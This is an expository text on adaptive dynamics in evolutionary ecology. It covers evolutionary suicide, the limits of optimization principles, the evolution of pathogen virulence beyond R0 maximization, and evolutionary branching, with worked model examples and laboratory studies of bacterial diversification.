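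This can happen in trees. A taller tree gets more light and shades its neighbors, so selection favors height, but wood uses energy that could have gone into seeds. J.B.S. Haldane pointed out in 1932 that such a process could end in extinction, as Dieckmann and Ferrière recount. They distinguish gradual deterioration, in which a population shrinks until it dies out by chance, from *evolutionary suicide*, in which selection itself drives the population to a point where it can no longer persist.

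Their example of suicide is a 2001 model by Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen, in which body size evolves. The fitness of a mutant y among residents x at density N is

b(y)N/(1 + N) − d − α(x − y)N.

Here b is fecundity, which is highest at an intermediate size, and d is the death rate. The factor N/(1 + N) reduces births in sparse populations, for instance because mates are hard to find. The last term represents competition, which hurts larger individuals less. If this competitive advantage is strong enough, selection always favors larger bodies, even beyond the size with the highest fecundity.

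Let d = 1 and α = 0.01 between individuals of equal size. As increasing body size reduces fecundity, the density falls as follows.

| Fecundity, b | Density |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98 |
| 1.5 | 47 |
| 1.3 | 25 |
| 1.21 | 10 |
| 1.20 | 0 |

Suppose the residents have b = 1.21 and a larger mutant has b = 1.20. The mutant can invade if its size reduces competition from residents by more than about 9 percent. As it takes over, it meets more others of its own size and loses this advantage. Births can then no longer match deaths at any density, and the population dies out.

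The sudden drop from 10 to 0 is essential. If density declined smoothly to zero as the trait approached a critical value, a population near that value would be too sparse for crowding to matter much. The fittest mutants would be those that grow best in an almost empty environment, and their traits lie further from the critical value. Selection would therefore move the population away from extinction.

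Evolution can drive a population extinct even when only one environmental variable matters, unlike in Gyllenberg and Parvinen's model, where density and body size both affect the mutant. Suppose bacteria secrete an enzyme that digests their food outside the cell, and a mutant grows faster because it doesn't make the enzyme. The only variable that matters is the amount of digested food, and more of it helps both types. The mutant has the lower R* and displaces the producers, but then no food is digested and the mutant dies out too. The R* rule correctly predicts which type wins the competition, but it doesn't guarantee that the winner can survive alone.

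### A second limiting resource

Suppose cells need both nitrogen and phosphorus, and whichever is scarcer relative to their needs limits growth. Each type now has two break-even concentrations. One type needs concentrations of at least 1 for nitrogen and 3 for phosphorus, and another needs 3 and 1. Only the first type can grow where nitrogen is at 2 and phosphorus at 4, and only the second can grow where nitrogen is at 4 and phosphorus at 2. These environments rank in opposite orders for the two types, so no single measure of environmental quality works for both.

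The outcome when they meet depends on how they consume the two nutrients. Suppose the inflow contains each nutrient at a concentration of 10. A resident draws both down in fixed proportions until one reaches its break-even level.

| Consumption | What the nitrogen-thrifty resident leaves | What the phosphorus-thrifty resident leaves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each type uses twice as much of the nutrient it needs at the higher concentration | Nitrogen 6.5, phosphorus 3 | Nitrogen 3, phosphorus 6.5 | Each can invade the other |
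| Each type uses twice as much of the nutrient it needs at the lower concentration | Nitrogen 1, phosphorus 5.5 | Nitrogen 5.5, phosphorus 1 | Neither can invade the other |

Both results, coexistence and mutual exclusion, violate antisymmetry, so no optimization principle exists.

Tilman had demonstrated coexistence of this kind in 1977, in 76 long-term competition experiments with two freshwater algae, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*. *Asterionella* won when phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* won when silicate limited both. They coexisted when each was limited by a different nutrient.

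An optimization principle can still hold with a second resource if every type that needs less of one also needs less of the other, because the ranking is then the same for both. Ecologists have usually assumed a trade-off, in which being good at acquiring one resource makes a type worse at acquiring another. Bernhardt and colleagues found no such trade-off in their algae. Populations that needed less nitrogen tended to need less phosphorus too, though the match was far from perfect. From the measured requirements and consumption, they predicted the outcome for 698 pairs of evolved populations competing for nitrogen and phosphorus. One population would exclude the other in 52 percent of pairs, the two would coexist stably in 28 percent, and the outcome would depend on which had a head start in 20 percent. These last two groups, nearly half the pairs, would violate antisymmetry at suitable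 supplies of the two nutrients, but Bernhardt and colleagues did not test the predictions by growing the pairs together.

Even a single resource can act in more than one dimension if it fluctuates. In the boom-and-bust model, every type responded to the same long-run average, but types A and B from the start of this section respond differently to scarcity and plenty. At D = 0.4, B grows and A declines if the concentration stays at 0.62. If the concentration is instead 0.2 half the time and 2 the other half, A grows and B declines.

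Living prey can produce such fluctuations without any outside disturbance. *Analysis of a functional response with prey-density dependent handling time* (Berardo and Geritz, 2021) explains how these fluctuations can allow two predators to share one prey species. A predator that spends a long time on each catch does better when prey is scarce, and one that quickly moves on does better when prey is common. The two can coexist only while the prey population keeps fluctuating. When Berardo and Geritz let predators evolve to adjust their handling time to the abundance of prey, the fluctuations eventually stopped, and coexistence was no longer possible.

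## Virulence: why pathogens rarely maximize their reproduction number

A pathogen's resource is the hosts it has not yet infected. Epidemiologists have long held that evolution maximizes R0, the number of new infections that one infection causes in a population otherwise free of the disease. But competing strains live in a population where the disease is already present.

### The standard model

Biologists once expected pathogens to become harmless, because a pathogen that kills its host destroys its own resource. Around 1980 they began to argue that selection can favor *virulence*, usually defined as the extra death rate of infected hosts, if it comes with faster transmission.

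The standard model divides hosts into susceptible, infected and recovered. An infected host infects others at a rate βS, where S is the density of susceptible hosts. It dies of other causes at a rate μ, dies of the disease at a rate α and recovers at a rate γ. (These rates have nothing to do with the functions α and β in the theorem.) An infection lasts 1/(μ + α + γ) on average, so a strain spreads if

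βS/(μ + α + γ) > 1.

In an uninfected population with S0 susceptible hosts, the left-hand side is R0. An established strain lowers S until the left-hand side equals 1, which leaves S0/R0 susceptible hosts. A mutant can invade exactly when its R0 is higher than the established strain's, so evolution maximizes R0 and minimizes the number of susceptible hosts.

The virulence that maximizes R0 depends on how transmission increases with virulence. If β is proportional to √α, for example, R0 is highest at α = μ + γ, the rate at which infections end for reasons other than death from the disease.

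### Four ways for host crowding to act

Gyllenberg and colleagues compare four models that differ only in how crowding affects the hosts. In all four, infected hosts neither recover nor reproduce. Without crowding, susceptible hosts give birth at rate b0 and all hosts die at rate d0. The parameter κ is the strength of crowding.

The table applies the models to two strains, with b0 = 1, d0 = 0.1 and κ = 0.5. Strain A is mild (β = 1, α = 0.1), and strain B transmits faster but also kills faster (β = 2, α = 0.8). I is the density of infected hosts.

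| Model | Effect of crowding | R0 of A and B | Susceptible hosts left by A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowers the birth rate by κ(S + I) | 9.0 and 4.0 | 0.20 and 0.45 | A displaces B |
| 2 | Raises the death rate by κS | 1.64 and 2.0 | 0.40 and 0.60 | A displaces B |
| 3 | Raises the death rate by κS² | 1.22 and 1.49 | 0.23 and 0.52 | A displaces B |
| 4 | Raises the death rate by κ(S + I) | 1.64 and 2.0 | 0.75 and 0.68 | A and B coexist |

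In Model 1, as in the standard model, evolution maximizes R0. B still spreads faster at first in an uninfected population, at a rate of 2.7 against 1.6 for A, and A outcompetes it only once susceptible hosts become scarce.

In model 2, the average number of new infections per infection is

R = βS/(α + d0 + κS).

This still rises with S for every strain, so the feedback is one-dimensional and monotone. Evolution therefore minimizes the break-even density, (α + d0)/(β − κ), which is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. R0 ranks B higher because it is calculated for an uninfected population, which is crowded. With 1.8 susceptible hosts, crowding alone kills at a rate of 0.9, so even hosts with the mild strain, A, die soon. Once the disease has thinned the population, A's mildness is an advantage because its hosts live much longer. R is 1.2 for A in a population where B is established, and 0.73 for B where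 A is established.

The feedback in model 3 is one-dimensional but not monotone. Additional susceptible hosts help a strain until their density reaches √[(α + d0)/κ], beyond which the extra deaths outweigh the extra transmission. This threshold differs between strains, so, as Metz and colleagues point out, no single measure of environmental quality can work for all of them.

A still displaces B in this model, but antisymmetry fails because in some pairs neither strain can invade the other. For example, let strain C have β = 0.6 and α = 0.05, and strain D have β = 2 and α = 1.3. C can grow only if S is between 0.36 and 0.84, so it cannot invade D, which leaves S at 0.90. D cannot invade C because C leaves S at 0.36, which is too low for D to grow.

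This failure requires a strain like C, which can persist once it is common but, with an R0 of 0.77, cannot invade an uninfected population. A strain with an R0 above 1 can grow at every susceptible-host density between its break-even point and S0, and no resident leaves more than S0. So among such strains, the one that leaves the fewest susceptible hosts still wins.

In model 4, infected hosts also add to crowding. Transmission depends on S, but the death rate depends on S + I, so the feedback has two dimensions. A leaves more susceptible hosts than B does, which helps B because it transmits faster. B leaves a smaller total population, which helps A because its infections last longer. Each strain therefore has an R slightly above 1 in the other's environment (1.04 for A and 1.03 for B), and no optimization principle exists.

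### Counting dimensions in more realistic models

Lion and Metz (2018), in *Beyond R0 maximisation*, give a test for whether evolution maximizes R0. It does if and only if one can write the R of a mutant Y in the residents' environment E as

R(Y|E) = [R0(Y) φ(E)]^q,

where q is positive and may depend on the traits of both strains. The exponent does not affect whether R is above 1, so the environment matters only through φ. In the standard model, φ is S/S0 and q is 1.

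In practice, one writes down R for a rare mutant and checks whether the quantities that the residents determine combine into one factor that is the same for every mutant. For a pathogen that must alternate between humans and mosquitoes, R depends on the densities of susceptible humans and susceptible mosquitoes only through the square root of their product, so the effective dimension is one and evolution maximizes R0.

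Most realistic additions to the standard model fail this test. Lion and Metz assume that more virulent strains transmit faster, and work out how the evolutionarily stable virulence in these cases differs from the virulence that maximizes R0.

| Addition to the model | What matters besides the total density of susceptible hosts | Virulence compared with the R0 optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding raises the death rate | Total host density | Lower if the disease thins the population |
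| One strain can take over a host from another (superinfection) | Density of infected hosts | Higher |
| Recovery gives only partial immunity to other strains | Density of recovered hosts | The same, unless the population splits |
| Infected parents pass on the pathogen at birth | Total host density, through the birth rate | Lower |
| The disease kills some kinds of host faster | Density of each kind of susceptible host | Between the optima for each kind |
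| Infection spreads mainly to neighbors | Arrangement of hosts around each infection | Often lower |

The first two effects are easy to calculate if β is proportional to √α. Suppose infections end for other reasons at a rate of 0.2 in an uninfected population, so R0 is highest at a virulence of 0.2. If the disease reduces population density and this lowers the rate to 0.15, the stable virulence falls to 0.15, because a host that would otherwise live longer can transmit the pathogen for longer if the infection doesn't kill it.

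If takeovers by other strains instead raise the rate to 0.3, the stable virulence is 0.3, because a strain gains less from keeping its host alive when it may soon lose that host to another strain. This increase occurs even if all strains are equally good at taking over hosts, and virulence rises further if more virulent strains are better at it.

When immunity to one strain only partly protects against others, a mutant that differs enough from the resident strain can infect some hosts that have recovered from it. Mutants very similar to the resident gain almost nothing from this, so evolution first leads to the R0 optimum. More distinct mutants may then invade, and the pathogen population may split into virulent and mild strains.

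Transmission from parent to offspring favors pathogens that keep their hosts alive and fertile. Once the disease is common, fewer hosts are susceptible and crowding suppresses births less, so transmission at birth matters more relative to other transmission than it does in an uninfected population.

Hosts that differ only in how easily they are infected don't add a dimension, because only a weighted total of susceptible hosts matters, and evolution still maximizes R0. If the disease also kills some hosts faster, strains can differ in which kind of host suits them best. Another optimization principle may still exist if a single variable, such as the rate at which susceptible hosts become infected, determines the density of both kinds of host.

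In a spatially structured population, a highly infectious strain uses up the susceptible hosts around it, so its own traits affect the environment it experiences. Describing that environment generally takes many variables. Lion and Metz report that local transmission favors lower virulence if neighboring infections are sufficiently related, but that a mixture of local and long-distance transmission can reverse this.

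### When R0 is a useful approximation

The R0 optimum can still be close to the right answer. Suppose feedback changes the rate at which infections end by a small amount δ. Lion and Metz show that the stable virulence then differs from the R0 optimum by approximately

βδ / [|β″|(μ + α + γ)²],

where β″ measures how sharply the curve of transmission against virulence bends at the optimum. For a given height and slope of the curve, a bend ten times as sharp makes the error a tenth as large. If transmission rises steeply and then levels off, the best virulence is near the bend whether infections last a little longer or a little less.

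This is the best argument for using R0, but it depends on knowing the trade-off curve. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* cites experiments in which intermediate virulence was best, but warns that many pathogens may not have this trade-off. The approximation also does not predict whether a population will split into several strains.

Myxoma virus, which Australia released in the mid-20th century to control rabbits, is the classic example. It initially killed about 99 percent of infected European rabbits, according to *Insights into molecular mechanisms of poxvirus evolution and host range*. Less deadly strains soon took over, and virulence stayed intermediate from about 1958 to 1980, though it rose slightly.

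Roy Anderson and Robert May compared the strains with the R0 optimum in 1982. They assumed that all strains transmitted equally well and that rabbits recovered more slowly from more virulent ones, and the virulence they predicted was too low. In 1987 Eduardo Massad added measurements of how transmission varied with virulence, and the prediction came closer to the strains found between 1975 and 1981. Lion and Metz repeated the calculation with a constant recovery rate and got nearly the same result, so transmission seems to matter most. The measured transmission curve bends sharply, and in that case the R0 optimum should be a good approximation.

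But the match did not last. Rabbits evolved resistance, and virulence rose again from about 1980. Lion and Metz attribute this to a second dimension of feedback, which arose because the virus now faced a mixture of hosts. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that resistance increased in steps rather than steadily, which suggests that food supply and the insects that carry the virus also had an influence. The virus also split into two lineages after 1974, possibly because rabbit fleas became established only in wetter areas. The split alone does not refute R0 maximization, because an optimization principle rules out lasting coexistence in one environment but allows different lineages to win in different regions.

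HIV seems to provide better support. In 2007 Christophe Fraser and colleagues found that the average amount of virus in the blood of untreated patients was close to the level that maximized their estimate of R0. But their data came from 1982 to 1993, when the epidemic had already changed people's behavior. Lion and Metz argue that the researchers therefore probably estimated R in the current environment rather than R0, and any ESS maximizes R in its own environment. The result suggests that HIV is well adapted to current conditions, but does not show how it would evolve if widespread treatment changed those conditions.

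### Marek's disease in poultry

Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, has become much deadlier since the 1950s. Vaccines introduced since 1970 protect chickens from the disease but don't stop them from catching and spreading the virus. In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (2015), Read, Baigent and colleagues infected vaccinated and unvaccinated chickens with five strains. The two deadliest strains killed all unvaccinated birds within ten days, before they had shed much virus, so unvaccinated birds with the mildest strain shed far more in total. Vaccinated birds survived much longer, and those with the deadliest strain shed more virus than those with the mildest.

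In a second experiment, Read and colleagues housed infected birds with healthy, unvaccinated ones. The two deadliest strains did not spread from unvaccinated infected birds to any of their companions, but they infected and killed every companion of the vaccinated birds.

Vaccination can therefore change which strain transmits best. Vaccination alone does not add a dimension, because farmers decide how many birds to vaccinate, just as an experimenter sets the flow rate in a chemostat. But in a flock with both vaccinated and unvaccinated birds, the virus can deplete the two groups at different rates, and the groups may favor different strains.

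The experiments show that vaccination can keep very deadly strains in circulation, but Read and colleagues stress that the results do not show that vaccination caused those strains to evolve. The later review *Livestock disease resilience* also found no direct evidence of this from transmission studies. It describes an opposite effect, in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill when they caught the virus from vaccinated birds. Bull and Antia (2022) add in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* that the theory behind the warning relies heavily on one particular trade-off between transmission, death and recovery.

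Farming practices offer another explanation. Rozins and Day (2016), in *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution*, model a barn that farmers empty, clean and restock every T days. A small fraction a of the infection carries over to the next flock. The number of susceptible birds rises and falls, but only its total over each cycle affects whether a mutant can invade. Evolution therefore maximizes

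β/(v − ln(a)/T),

where v is the death rate from the disease. Emptying and cleaning the barn acts like an extra death rate of −ln(a)/T.

If a is 0.1 for every strain, this rate is 0.055 per day for a 42-day cycle and 0.027 for an 84-day cycle. With transmission proportional to √v, halving the birds' time in the barn therefore doubles the best virulence. This fits the halving of the lifespan of chickens raised for meat over the industry's history. More thorough cleaning also favors virulence if it does not eliminate the virus. But crowding more birds into a barn increases the carryover and favors milder strains, contrary to the common suspicion that dense flocks breed deadlier disease. The model shows how these practices could affect virulence, but not how much of its historical increase they caused.

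### A fish virus that became deadlier

Infectious hematopoietic necrosis virus spread from sockeye salmon to farmed rainbow trout in the late 1960s. Loeher, Kurath and colleagues (2025), in *Virulence evolution of a salmonid virus following a host jump*, tested stored virus samples from 1974 to 2017 on fish not known to have been bred for resistance. This separates changes in the virus from changes in its hosts, which is rarely possible for diseases in the wild.

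Among the 11 samples of the trout lineage, the odds that an infected trout died rose by an average of 2.3 percent with each later year of collection. This estimate is uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 5.1). The newest sample was about 1.4 times as likely to kill a trout as those from the 1970s. The older lineage showed no such trend in sockeye salmon.

Both this increase and the early decline in myxoma virus are compatible with an intermediate optimum, since a virus can be either above or below its optimal virulence when it enters a new host. More virulent strains of the trout virus appear to shed for longer, which suggests that virulence is advantageous. But Loeher and colleagues note that nobody has yet directly measured transmission in the trout lineage, so it is unknown whether R0 rose along with virulence.

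## Evolutionary branching at fitness minima

In some of the disease models above, a pathogen population can split into mild and virulent strains. The bird population in the beak model can also split when birds compete only with others whose beaks are almost the same size (σ = 0.5), because selection then leads the population to a fitness minimum, where mutants with larger or smaller beaks can invade.

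A population can evolve to a fitness minimum even though every successful mutant along the way was fitter than the residents it replaced. Each mutant was fitter in the environment of those residents, and that environment disappeared as the mutant spread.

### Why the minimum follows the population

The standard model of this process resembles the beak model but uses bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves for both the food supply and competition. Dieckmann and Doebeli (1999), in *On the Origin of Species by Sympatric Speciation*, used it to study how one species might become two without geographic separation. A resident population with trait x settles at the density K(x), and competition between types x and y weakens as they become more different:

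K(x) = exp[−x²/(2σK²)], α(y − x) = exp[−(y − x)²/(2σα²)].

Here σK measures how wide a range of traits the food supply supports, and σα how different two types can be and still compete strongly. As before, invasion fitness is

s(y|x) = 1 − α(y − x)K(x)/K(y).

The selection gradient is D(x) = −x/σK², so small mutations always lead the population towards x = 0, where food is most abundant. The width of competition, σα, does not appear in the gradient.

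When σα = 1 and σK = 2, the least fit type in a population of residents with trait x has trait 4x/3, which is further from the center than the residents are. When the residents are at 0.9, this minimum is at 1.2, and when they reach 0.3, it is at 0.4. The residents always move away from the minimum and toward 0, but the minimum also moves toward 0, and the two coincide at x = 0.

A mutant at 0.5 then has a carrying capacity 3 percent lower than the residents', but it experiences 12 percent less competition from them. Its fitness is about 0.09, as is that of a mutant at −0.5. With the widths reversed (σα = 2 and σK = 1), the population also evolves to 0, but a mutant at 0.5 has a carrying capacity 12 percent lower and experiences only 3 percent less competition. Its fitness is −0.10, and x = 0 is an ESS.

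In general, x = 0 is a fitness minimum if σα is smaller than σK. Dieckmann and Doebeli explain that the benefit of avoiding the crowded optimum then outweighs the loss of carrying capacity. The corresponding threshold in the beak model is σ = 0.71, so x = 0 was an ESS with σ = 1 and a fitness minimum with σ = 0.5.

### Approach and invasion are separate conditions

Whether evolution approaches a singular strategy and whether mutants can invade it once it is established depend on different properties of s(y|x). In their 1998 paper, Geritz and colleagues express both through two curvatures at the singular strategy x*:

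- C_M = ∂²s/∂y², the curvature of fitness as the mutant's trait varies.
- C_R = ∂²s/∂x², the curvature as the resident's trait varies.

No nearby mutant can invade x* if fitness has a peak there, that is, if

C_M < 0.

Evolution approaches x* if the selection gradient is positive below it and negative above it, so D(x) must decrease as x passes x*. The slope of D is ∂²s/∂x∂y + ∂²s/∂y². The mixed derivative can be eliminated because s is zero everywhere on the diagonal, which implies that C_R + 2∂²s/∂x∂y + C_M = 0. The slope of D is therefore (C_M − C_R)/2, and evolution approaches x* if

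C_R > C_M.

Biologists call this property *convergence stability*. Both conditions can hold when C_M is positive, as long as C_R is larger. In the standard competition model, C_M is 1/σα² − 1/σK² and C_R is 1/σα² + 1/σK². C_R is always larger, and C_M is positive when σα is smaller than σK. For example, with σα = 1 and σK = 2, C_M is 0.75 and C_R is 1.25.

The same curvatures determine two more properties. The singular strategy can invade nearby residents if C_R > 0, and pairs of types near it can coexist if C_R + C_M > 0. Excluding borderline cases, there are eight combinations.

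| Can nearby mutants invade it? | Does evolution approach it? | Can it invade nearby residents? | Can types near it coexist? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Branching point |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Endpoint, with temporary coexistence nearby |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Endpoint |
| No | Yes | No | No | Endpoint, reached only by ever smaller steps from one side |
| No | No | No | No | An ESS that small mutations do not reach |
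| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Evolution leads away |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Evolution leads away |
| Yes | No | No | No | Evolution leads away |

In the fifth row, the strategy is an ESS and would resist every nearby mutant, but a population that starts close to it evolves away from it. This is a problem for anyone who predicts evolution by looking for an ESS. In the first row, evolution leads to a point that is not an ESS. Dieckmann and Ferrière find this more disturbing, because it means that even the outcomes gradual evolution does reach may not be evolutionarily stable.

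### Why an optimization principle rules out branching

If an optimization principle ψ exists, invasion fitness has the form f(y, x)[ψ(y) − ψ(x)] with f positive. At a singular strategy the slope of ψ is zero, so the curvatures are simply

C_M = f ψ″ and C_R = −f ψ″.

Thus C_R = −C_M, which Metz and Geritz describe as the local form of sign antisymmetry. The condition for approach, C_R > C_M, then holds exactly when C_M is negative, so an attracting point must be a fitness maximum. Nearby types cannot coexist, because C_R + C_M is zero. Of the eight kinds of singular strategy, only two borderline cases remain: peaks of ψ, which are attracting and resist invasion, and valleys of ψ, which do neither.

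In the competition model, the sum C_R + C_M is 2/σα². As σα grows, the sum approaches zero, its value under an optimization principle. Nearby types can coexist whenever the sum is positive, but branching requires feedback to depart further from the optimization case, with the sum exceeding 2/σK².

The lack of an optimization principle is therefore not enough for branching. Geritz and colleagues give another example from evolutionary game theory, where the trait is often the probability of choosing one of two actions. A mutant's fitness is then the weighted average of the two actions' payoffs against the residents, so it is linear in the mutant's trait and C_M is zero. Once the population reaches an intermediate ESS, all mutants do equally well, so selection does not drive them apart.

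### How one population becomes two

Coexistence begins just before the population reaches the branching point. With σα = 1 and σK = 2, two types x and y coexist if they differ by more than a quarter of |x + y|. If each mutation changes the trait by 0.05, a mutant at 0.45 displaces residents at 0.5 because the two types are too close, but a mutant at 0.05 coexists with residents at 0.1.

Selection now acts differently. Near the branching point, the fitness of a new mutant y among residents x₁ and x₂ is approximately

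½ C_M (y − x₁)(y − x₂).

The product is negative between the two residents and positive outside them. Since C_M is positive, only mutants outside the pair can invade. Each invasion briefly creates three coexisting types, and the middle one dies out, leaving the remaining two further apart than before. At an ESS, C_M is negative, so only mutants between the residents can invade, and any coexisting pair moves closer together.

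For example, when residents at −0.5 and 0.5 coexist, a mutant at 0.7 has a fitness of 0.06. Mutants at 0.3 and 0 have fitnesses of −0.04 and −0.06. The original type can no longer return because it competes with a population on each side.

Geritz and colleagues call this process *evolutionary branching*. It can happen however small the mutations are, but with smaller mutations the population must get closer to the branching point before two types can coexist. The population fails to split only in a model with infinitely small mutations. These results assume that offspring resemble a single parent. In sexual populations, mating between the two groups can prevent the split.

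In the competition model, the two branches move apart until they reach trait values of about −0.99 and 0.99. The selection gradient is zero there, but each type is at a fitness minimum, with curvature 0.32, so each can split again.

### Generalists and specialists in three habitats

Whether branching continues depends on the ecology. Geritz and colleagues analyze a version of Howard Levene's 1953 model in which organisms live in three patches of equal size. Juveniles land in patches at random. Their chance of surviving is highest when their trait matches the patch's optimum, which is −d, 0 or d, and falls off along a bell-shaped curve of width w. The survivors in each patch then get the available space at random.

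A population always evolves to the generalist trait 0. We can see when it stays there by comparing a mutant with trait 0.5 to the generalist, with w set to 1.

| Distance d between optima | Mutant's survival relative to the generalist's in the three patches | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54, 0.88 and 1.45 | 0.96 | Mutant declines |
| 1.5 | 0.42, 0.88 and 1.87 | 1.06 | Mutant spreads |

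When the patches differ more, the mutant gains more in one than it loses in the other two. The generalist becomes a branching point when d/w exceeds 1.22.

If d/w is between 1.22 and 2.10, the population splits only once. Each of the two types monopolizes one outer patch, and they share the middle one. Above 2.10, the first split produces a specialist for one outer patch and a relative generalist for the other two. The generalist later splits, leaving a specialist in each patch. Chance determines which outer patch gets its specialist first.

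Three specialists are already evolutionarily stable together at a d/w of 1.93, but small mutations can't produce them from one or two types until d/w reaches 2.10. Between these values, the number of types depends on how many there were at the start.

Environments that vary over time can have similar effects. *A general condition for adaptive genetic polymorphism* (Svardal, Rueffler and Hermisson, 2014) summarizes earlier models in which branching needs either large, lasting differences between places and little migration between them, or fluctuations over time and enough overlap between generations. The paper's own model combines the two kinds of variation.

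### How many types can coexist

In the patch model there can never be more than three types, because only three environmental variables respond to the population: the intensity of competition in each patch. This is a case of a general limit. If n types coexist at equilibrium, each must have zero fitness in the environment they share, which gives n equations:

ρ(X₁, E) = 0, ρ(X₂, E) = 0, …, ρ(Xₙ, E) = 0.

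If the environment affects fitness through k variables, the n equations have only k unknowns and generally have no solution when n is greater than k. So k variables generally allow at most k types to coexist. This generalizes the ecologists' rule that the number of competing species cannot exceed the number of resources, since predators, parasites and crowding count as variables too.

Branching therefore requires at least two dimensions of feedback. But the limit is only an upper bound, so a population with two-dimensional feedback may have no branching point, and two types in it may exclude each other.

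Kisdi and Geritz (2016), in *Adaptive dynamics of saturated polymorphisms*, point out that the standard competition model has infinitely many dimensions, because the amount of competition felt at each trait value is a separate variable. The number of variables therefore sets no finite limit on how many types can coexist, but infinitely many types could coexist only by an exact coincidence. They expect real environments to have many variables too, most with weak effects. A weak variable allows an additional type to coexist only within a narrow range of traits, so a model with few variables can still be a good approximation.

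Fluctuations can raise the limit. For example, if predators interfere with one another's hunting, the growth rate of their prey may depend on both the number of predators and the square of that number. In a constant environment, the number determines its square. If the number fluctuates, its average no longer determines the average of its square, so the environment may gain a dimension.

### Communities with no room for another type

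Kisdi and Geritz call a community *saturated* when it contains as many types as there are environmental variables. It cannot branch further, because the types cannot outnumber the variables. In a saturated community, a combination of traits at which selection vanishes for every type once again attracts evolution if and only if nearby mutants cannot invade it. This is true however fast each type evolves relative to the others, although these relative speeds generally matter in communities with fewer types.

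The reason is that small evolutionary changes near such a point hardly alter the environment. With two types and two environmental variables, the requirement that both types break even determines both variables. If one type's trait changes slightly at a point where selection on small changes has vanished, its growth rate barely changes. Both types therefore still almost break even in the old environment, so the environment stays almost the same. Each type is on a nearly fixed fitness curve, so it moves towards a peak and away from a valley.

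An optimization principle is the case with one environmental variable and one type, provided the feedback is monotone. With one variable, evolution minimizes environmental quality. With two, assuming more of each is always better, improving one variable must worsen the other for the residents to keep breaking even. At a stable pair, each variable is at a minimum with respect to one type's trait and at a maximum with respect to the other's, so evolution does not lead to a worst possible environment.

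Kisdi and Geritz illustrate this with two strains of a pathogen whose hosts also have a predator. A strain's growth depends on the density of susceptible hosts and the density of predators. If two strains coexist, their traits alone determine these densities, so one can find the stable pair without knowing how fast hosts reproduce or what else the predators eat.

Those details do determine whether evolution can reach the pair. The predators also hunt another prey species, and Kisdi and Geritz vary its capture rate.

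| Capture rate of the other prey | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | A single strain can branch and evolve into the stable pair |
| 0.5 | A single strain cannot branch, but two strains that already coexist can evolve into the stable pair |
| 1.25 | The pair cannot coexist, and the less virulent strain dies out |

The stable pair has the same traits in all three cases. A small change elsewhere in the food web can therefore determine whether the pathogen diversifies, without changing the traits the two strains would have.

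### Evolution that never settles

A population may never reach an evolutionary endpoint. In some models, a population branches into two types, one type later dies out, and the surviving type evolves back to the branching point and branches again. An optimization principle would rule out such cycles.

*Coupled fast and slow feedbacks lead to continual evolution* (Wortel, Peters and Stenseth, 2019) identifies conditions under which evolution never stops, even with a single trait and no outside changes such as shifts in climate. These conditions combine a fast positive feedback, in which each type does better when it is common, with a slow negative one. For instance, insects might choose between two host plants, one of which can develop defenses. Insects benefit from sharing a plant, perhaps because they find mates there. While most of them use the plant that can defend itself, its defenses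 slowly build up until the other plant is the better choice. The population then switches quickly, because the other plant becomes more attractive as more insects use it. The defenses then decline, and the population switches back.

Wortel and colleagues prove that such cycles occur for a wide range of growth functions, from almost all starting points, if mutation and the negative feedback are slow enough. In their simulations of two types, slow mutation and feedback produced cycles, while rates 200 times higher led to a steady state. Without mutation, one type died out and could not return. The proof requires a particular combination of feedbacks, and it does not show how common that combination is in nature.

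### Diversification in bacteria

Bacteria evolve fast enough for biologists to watch one type become several. Evidence of branching should show not only that these types coexist, but also that the population first evolved by small steps towards a point where selection favored types on both sides of it.

In 1998 Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano reported growing genetically uniform populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in small vials of nutrient broth. In still vials, the bacteria diversified within days into three main types: a smooth type that lives in the liquid, a wrinkly type that forms a mat on the surface, and a fuzzy type that lives at the bottom. This diversity did not develop in shaken vials, where mixing removed the differences between these habitats. When types from the still vials competed in pairs, a rare type could usually invade a common one.

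The experiment shows that habitat structure allows coexistence, and mutual invasion rules out an optimization principle. But a single mutation can turn a smooth cell into a wrinkly one, which is a large jump into an empty habitat rather than a gradual approach to a fitness minimum.

The case for branching is stronger in *Escherichia coli* that live on a mixture of glucose and acetate. In 2004, Maren Friesen and colleagues described 12 populations descended from one strain. After 1,000 generations, all 12 contained colonies of varied sizes, and five had clearly split into two groups. Both groups consumed glucose first, then switched to acetate, but one grew better on glucose and the other much better on acetate. Each group could increase when rare. The team also modeled the switch between the two foods and found that the model could have a branching point.

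In 2013, Matthew Herron and Michael Doebeli examined how such splits happened by sequencing DNA from frozen samples of three of these populations and tracing when each mutation spread. The populations had diversified in similar ways, often through mutations in the same genes and sometimes at the same position in the DNA. The order of events suggested that mutations producing one way of using the two foods changed the environment and allowed the other to invade. Branching requires this feedback, but the samples do not directly show that the populations were at fitness minima when they split, and a few mutations of fairly large effect could produce a similar history.

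Diversity can also evolve when experimenters supply only one usable food. In the long-term experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, 12 populations of *E. coli* grow on a limited daily supply of glucose. Benjamin Good and colleagues (2017) sequenced samples taken every 500 generations over 60,000 generations. In nine populations, they found two lineages that had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations while both continued to evolve. In the best-studied population, one lineage grows faster on glucose and the other makes better use of substances that the first releases, so the bacteria themselves added a second dimension to their environment.

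The sequences are good evidence of lasting coexistence, but they do not show whether it began with branching. Joao Ascensao and colleagues (2023) studied the two lineages of that population from soon after they diverged. They disabled genes throughout the genome in both lineages and in their ancestor, and measured how well the mutants grew. The effect of disabling a gene often depended on the lineage and on which other bacteria were present. Similar measurements made just before and after a split could test whether selection changes from favoring one direction to favoring both.

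## Sex, large mutations and finite populations

The theory of branching, which biologists call *adaptive dynamics*, assumes that offspring inherit the trait from a single parent, that mutations are rare and have small effects, and that populations are very large and well mixed. The bacteria in these experiments fit the theory fairly well, because they reproduce clonally and live in populations of millions. Many plants and animals violate several of these assumptions.

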